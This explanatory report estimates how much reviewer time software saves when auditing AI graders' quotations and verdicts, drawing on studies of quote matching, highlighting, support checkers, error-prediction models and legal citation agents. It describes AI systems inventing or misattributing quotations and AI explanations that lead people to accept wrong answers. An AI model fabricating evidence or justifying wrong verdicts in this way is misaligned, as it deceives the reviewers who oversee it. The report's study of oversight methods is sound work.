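Suppose a reviewer has to audit 1,000 verdicts, each with one quotation. It takes 40 seconds to find a passage in the graded text and 30 seconds to judge whether it supports the verdict. These times are invented, but they show where the savings come from. Let n be the number of verdicts, a the share of quotations that software locates, L the time to find a passage by hand, and J the time to judge it:

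> total time = n × (1 − a) × L + n × J

Without software, a is 0 and the audit takes 70,000 seconds, or 19.4 hours. If software locates 97% of the quotations, the reviewer searches for only 30 of them and the audit takes 8.7 hours. The reviewer spends nearly all of that time judging whether the 1,000 quotations support the verdicts, and the software does not shorten that work. Locating the last 3% would save another 20 minutes.

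Fixing a poor search saves much more reviewing time. For the grader that Anichkov and colleagues studied, exact matching missed 37.7% of quotations, but only 6.3% were absent from the answers. At the invented review times, a reviewer would spend 4.2 hours per 1,000 verdicts looking for the quotations that exact matching missed, with 0.7 hours going to absent quotations and 3.5 hours to false alarms.

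The formula probably understates how much work an invented quotation makes for a reviewer, who has to read to the end to find that the sentence is missing. The search for a genuine sentence can stop once it is found. If the grader cites sentence numbers instead of quoting, software can locate almost every passage, although a number may lead to the wrong passage.

### Finding the passage faster

The clearest measurements of reviewing time come from data extraction rather than grading. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed 162 members of the public as they checked AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong.

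One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, and a third had an explanation from a language model prompted to justify the answer. The last three columns of the table are estimates calculated from the study's averages.

| What the reader had | Seconds per answer | Correct judgments | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Errors caught per hour |
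|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% | 17 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% | 26 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% | 17 |

The paragraphs reduced the time by 28%, with no significant loss of accuracy. At that rate, 1,000 answers would take 9.2 hours to review instead of 12.7. The saving is smaller than in the invented example, probably because a short news article doesn't take long to search. It could be much larger for a coding transcript.

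The explanation saved even more time, but people who read it missed more than half of the wrong answers. They caught about as many errors per hour as readers of the full article, so they saved time largely by accepting answers too readily. An AI grader's explanation could have the same effect on a reviewer, particularly if it appears beside a genuine quotation.

However, readers who had the paragraphs rejected more of the right answers, possibly because the paragraphs didn't contain everything needed to confirm an answer. They also judged lists and summaries less accurately than readers of the full article did, though that difference was not statistically significant. A reviewer should therefore be able to open the full text from the quotation.

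Highlighting can speed up checking in a similar way. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model marks the key facts in a question and where its answer uses them. In a test, 63 students judged answers, half of them wrong, to mathematics and reading questions. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same answers without them.

Highlights reduced the students' average time from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds. Students who saw them recognised more of the right answers (84.5% against 78.8%) but fewer of the wrong ones (54.8% against 72.2%). Because they worked faster, they still caught about 21 errors per hour, the same as students without highlights.

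By these figures, highlights would improve overall accuracy if more than about 75% of the answers were right, as most graders' verdicts are. But an auditor mainly wants to find the wrong answers, and students missed about 45 out of 100 of those with highlights and 28 without. The results varied widely between students, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

### Letting software judge some of the evidence

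After software has located the passages, judging them takes most of the remaining time. A support checker can shorten this work by approving some quotations without a person reading them. In the earlier example based on GauntletScore's average rates, the checker flagged 240 of 1,000 quotations. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer would judge those in two hours, instead of 8.3 hours for all 1,000, but 23 of the 100 bad quotations would go unread.

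Requiring two different checks to agree can make it safer to approve evidence. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond fabrication*, checking whether numbers in research papers written by AI agents came from the experiments the papers described. Of the 256 numbers they labelled by hand, 211 were reported results and most of the rest were settings.

Of those 211 results, 53 lacked support. In 47 of these, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else, such as another experiment or measure. In the other six, the number was not in the files. Searching the files only for the number therefore accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results.

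The researchers built a checker that also compares the words around the number. Let C be the set of words near the number in the paper, and E the set of words in the label and file path of a matching result:

> score = number of words in both sets ÷ √(number in either set × number in C)

If C has eight words, E has six and they share three, the score is 3/√(11 × 8), or 0.32. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the calculation for up to ten nearby false values, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751 in place of 0.8749. It certifies the number only if the true value scores higher than every false one.

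One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749. The checker found a result of 0.87487 with "entropy" in its label and certified the number. Another paper reported an encoder's result as 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those (92%) had proper support. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best matches for each number and asked it to judge them. On the 129 results that they had not used for tuning, the two checks sorted the evidence into three groups:

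| Decision | Results | Unsupported results |
|---|---|---|
| Checker and model both accept | 52 | 1 |
| Only the model accepts | 50 | 10 |
| Model rejects | 27 | 24 |

When the checker and the model both accepted a result, they were right 98% of the time (precision), and they accepted 54% of all supported results (recall). Requiring the model's agreement removed five of the checker's six mistakes without losing any correct certifications.

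A reviewer could skip the 52 results that both the checker and the model accepted and start with the 27 that the model rejected. But the labelled sample contained more certified results than usual. The checker certified only 23% of a set with ordinary proportions, so the saving there would be smaller. If it could certify the same share of a grader's quotations, the reviewer in the invented example would save about 1.9 hours of judging.

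The 50 results that only the model accepted still need a human check, because one in five was unsupported. In the final test sample, an estimated 57% of the results that the checker did not certify were supported, so uncertified results should not all be treated as errors. The checker often missed the support because a sentence contained several numbers or the agent had given the result a vague label.

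### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

A reviewer can save the most time by reading only the verdicts most likely to be wrong. *VERDI* estimates this likelihood from the record the grader has already written, so it needs no further model calls. The job-search company Indeed tested it on graders that check AI-written text against documents such as CVs and job adverts.

The grader first lists the claims in the text, checks each against the document, and gives a verdict. A program then calculates seven features of the record:

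| Feature | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Evidence Grounding Score | The share of quoted text that it finds in the source |
| Step-verdict alignment | The share of the grader's intermediate conclusions that agree with its verdict |
| Claim-level margin | The share of claims on the majority side |
| Length | The number of words in the record |
| Hedging | The number of words such as "partially" and "unclear" |
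| Negation | The number of words such as "not" and "never" |
| Quotation count | The number of quotations |

The Evidence Grounding Score gives long quotations more weight than short ones:

> score = total length of the quotations found in the source ÷ total length of all the quotations

Suppose a grader quotes the 11-word sentence about fifteen minutes from the chest-pain reply, along with an invented four-word phrase. Since 11 of the 15 quoted words come from the reply, the score measured in words is 0.73. The program counts a quotation as found if at least 80% of its words overlap with the source, so it would also accept the sentence with "five" in place of "fifteen".

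A grader can lower this score by correctly flagging a fabricated claim. In an example from the paper, an AI-written profile includes the claim "Led cross-functional team of 12", which is not in the candidate's CV. The grader quotes the claim and rightly labels it fabricated, but the quote lowers the score because its words are not in the CV. The program could avoid this if the grader stored claims and evidence in separate fields and the score used only the evidence.

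Step-verdict alignment has a similar problem. The profile contains two true claims and one fabricated claim, which is enough for a verdict of "no". Only one of the three intermediate conclusions agrees with that verdict, so the alignment is 1/3 by the paper's definition, although its appendix gives 2/3. With nine true claims and one false one, a correct "no" would have an alignment of 1/10.

A logistic regression combines the seven features into a probability that the verdict is correct:

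> probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Here x₁ to x₇ are the features, and the regression learns the weights b₀ to b₇ from verdicts that people have labelled. The system flags a verdict for review if its probability is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold to maximise the share of errors flagged minus the share of correct verdicts flagged.

The reported results cover three criteria, with GPT-5.4 mini as the grader. Q2 is whether claims about a candidate are accurate, Q4 is whether details such as dates and quantities match the source, and Q5 is whether the chosen content is relevant. The counts below are approximations calculated from the published percentages.

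| Criterion | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Flagged for review | Wrong among the flagged | Wrong in a random sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 | 364 | 62 | 64 | 44 | 11 |
| Q4 | 473 | 77 | 108 | 68 | 18 |
| Q5 | 369 | 43 | 82 | 34 | 10 |

On Q4, reviewing only the 22.9% of verdicts that were flagged caught 87.7% of the errors. More than 60% of the flagged verdicts were wrong, so a reviewer would find nearly four times as many errors as in a random sample of the same size. In the invented audit of 1,000 verdicts, a reviewer would read 229 in about two hours instead of all 1,000 in 8.7 hours, and would miss about 20 of the 163 errors.

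These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers seem to have chosen the threshold using the same verdicts they tested it on. A developer should set the threshold on one set of labelled verdicts and test it on another.

### How much the quotations helped

It is unclear whether checking quotations contributed much to this success. The researchers compared combinations of features by how often they gave a correct verdict a higher score than a wrong one (guessing gives 0.5). On Indeed's own data with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, all seven features together scored 0.832, while the four simple counts alone (length, hedging, negation and quotations) scored 0.843. With GPT-5.4 mini, the full set did better, scoring 0.754 against 0.717 for the four counts.

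The study does not test the Evidence Grounding Score separately, but removing it along with the claim-level margin changed the result by no more than 0.014 on any of the four datasets, which suggests the score added little. On three of the datasets, results were very slightly better without the two measures. This is probably because a grader that copies evidence accurately gets a high score whether its verdict is right or wrong.

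The prediction also misses graders that are consistently wrong. In a test with claims about Wikipedia articles, 59% of the wrong verdicts had an alignment of at least 0.8, so reviewers should also read a random sample of the verdicts the system didn't flag.

Weights learned on one task may be useless on another. When the researchers trained the regression on Indeed's data and tested it on news summaries, it scored 0.517, barely better than guessing. It also scored only 0.459 on a criterion about exaggerated promises, where the records contain little evidence to analyse. To use the method, a developer needs labelled verdicts from the same kind of task.

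### Asking the grader again and reviewing disagreements

Running a grader repeatedly on the same sentence gives another measure of its confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a Google DeepMind grader that searches the web, quotes evidence and judges whether sentences written by Gemini are accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence.

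Human reviewers received 280 of the 1,918 sentences because the confidence was 0.62 or lower. The published accuracy figures imply that those 280 contained about 111 of the grader's 236 errors. Reviewing 15% of the sentences would therefore expose about 47% of the errors, roughly three times as many as reviewing a random sample of the same size.

Having the same people review every sentence would have made the results worse. The grader was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, while the majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 uncertain sentences, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the grader 60.5%. Using human verdicts for only those sentences raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

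Showing the raters the grader's search results and quotations raised accuracy again, to 91.3%. The raters took about four minutes over each judgment, and the vote combined several judgments per sentence. Jain and colleagues did not report whether the quotations saved time.

In a separate experiment on the uncertain sentences, showing individual raters quotations and search results raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the grader was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the grader's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the grader was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than raters with no help when it was wrong.

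In a later round, when the raters were more experienced, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on these sentences, and showing them the grader's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate. A review tool should therefore show the quotation but reveal the verdict only after the reviewer has decided. The developer should also test from time to time whether the quotation still helps.

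### Colouring quotations by how well they match

Another approach is to mark doubtful quotations where people will see them and let them decide what to check. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* with 26 creative professionals who had worked on stories about climate change. An AI assistant helped them develop script ideas, quoting from a collection of 162 documents. The same display could show a grader's quotations, although this study used a writing assistant.

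Each participant did two 20-minute tasks, one with each version of the assistant. Both versions had numbered citations that opened the source. One also underlined each quotation in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking the underlined words opened the document at the quoted passage.

The underlines drew attention to the right places. Participants hovered over each yellow or red quotation 3.2 times on average, compared with 0.9 times for each green one. Each participant hovered over citations and quotations an average of 21.4 times with the coloured version and 3.5 times with the plain one.

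That sixfold increase overstates the change, because hovering over a quotation did nothing in the plain version. About 95% of the hovers in the coloured version were over underlines. Hovers over the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell to about 1.2 per person.

Opening the sources is better evidence of checking, but it increased less. Participants opened an average of 2.6 documents each with underlines and 1.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They made more visits of under 30 seconds with underlines, which suggests that some used the links for quick checks.

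The program flagged 84 of 1,340 quotations with yellow or red warnings, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of these (94%) were wrong. The assistant had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. A reviewer who checked only the 84 would have skipped 94% of the quotations and checked only five unnecessarily.

The researchers did not check the green quotations, so how many errors the program missed is unknown. They also did not measure whether participants noticed the wrong quotations. Participants trusted the coloured version more, with an average rating of 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.6. That could be a problem if they thought green meant that a quotation supported the claim, when it meant only that the words were in the source.

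### When the source is hard to reach

Software saves less time on quotations from outside sources, because it may not have the text to search. *Who Checks the Citations?* measures this difficulty for American court opinions. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents look for them using the free database CourtListener and the web.

The test set included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere for the case first. Each false alarm gives a person another citation to trace, often in a paid database.

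GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, and a better model could not find page numbers that aren't in the document. For many cases, page numbers are available only from commercial services.

As Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a database lookup can reveal an invented case or a mismatched name, but checking a quotation, a page number or the meaning of a ruling requires the opinion itself. Even a free database may not allow automated searches. Canada's CanLII gives the public access to most court opinions but does not allow automated agents, so people still have to search it themselves.

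Suppose the software in the invented audit can't open the sources for 200 of the 1,000 quotations. Even if it located all the others, finding those 200 passages by hand would take about 2.2 hours at 40 seconds each. It would probably take longer, because 40 seconds is little time to find and open a court opinion.

### What false alarms cost

False alarms can use up much of the time that a checker saves. Among the legal agents, the GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were right. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its warnings were right.

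| For every 100 planted errors | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 84 | 63 |
| False alarms | 122 | 20 |
| Total warnings to check | 207 | 83 |

If a person needed ten minutes to check each warning (also an invented figure), checking the GPT-5 agent's warnings would take about 34 hours and checking Claude Code's about 14. The GPT-5 agent would find about 22 more errors, but the person would have to check nearly six extra warnings for each one. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a court filing, where one invented case can lead to sanctions, but not for a routine test of a chatbot.

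The researchers put errors in about a quarter of the citations in the full dataset. Ordinary briefs would have fewer errors, so if an agent wrongly flags the same share of correct citations in them, a larger proportion of its warnings will be false. The same is true of any check on a grader's quotations, so a developer should estimate the reviewing work using the grader's normal error rate, not the rate in a test set with planted mistakes.

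### Which savings have figures from graders

The evidence from studies of graders is strongest for choosing which verdicts to review. *VERDI* and a study by Jain and colleagues both tested working graders and found that a small group of suspect verdicts contained a large share of the errors. Neither study compared how long reviewers took with and without this help, so the savings in hours are estimates.

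The match rates from Anichkov and colleagues show how much of one grader's evidence a program can find. But the measured times come from people checking extracted data and answers to mathematics and reading questions. The research on judging whether a passage supports a claim is even less like grading, since it mainly covers summaries, answers to questions and numbers in research papers.

A developer can fill this gap with a small trial. Reviewers would check 200 verdicts whose correct answers are already known, half with the quotations highlighted and half without, in random order. At the invented review times, the trial would take about three hours. The developer should record both how long the reviewers take and how many wrong verdicts they catch.
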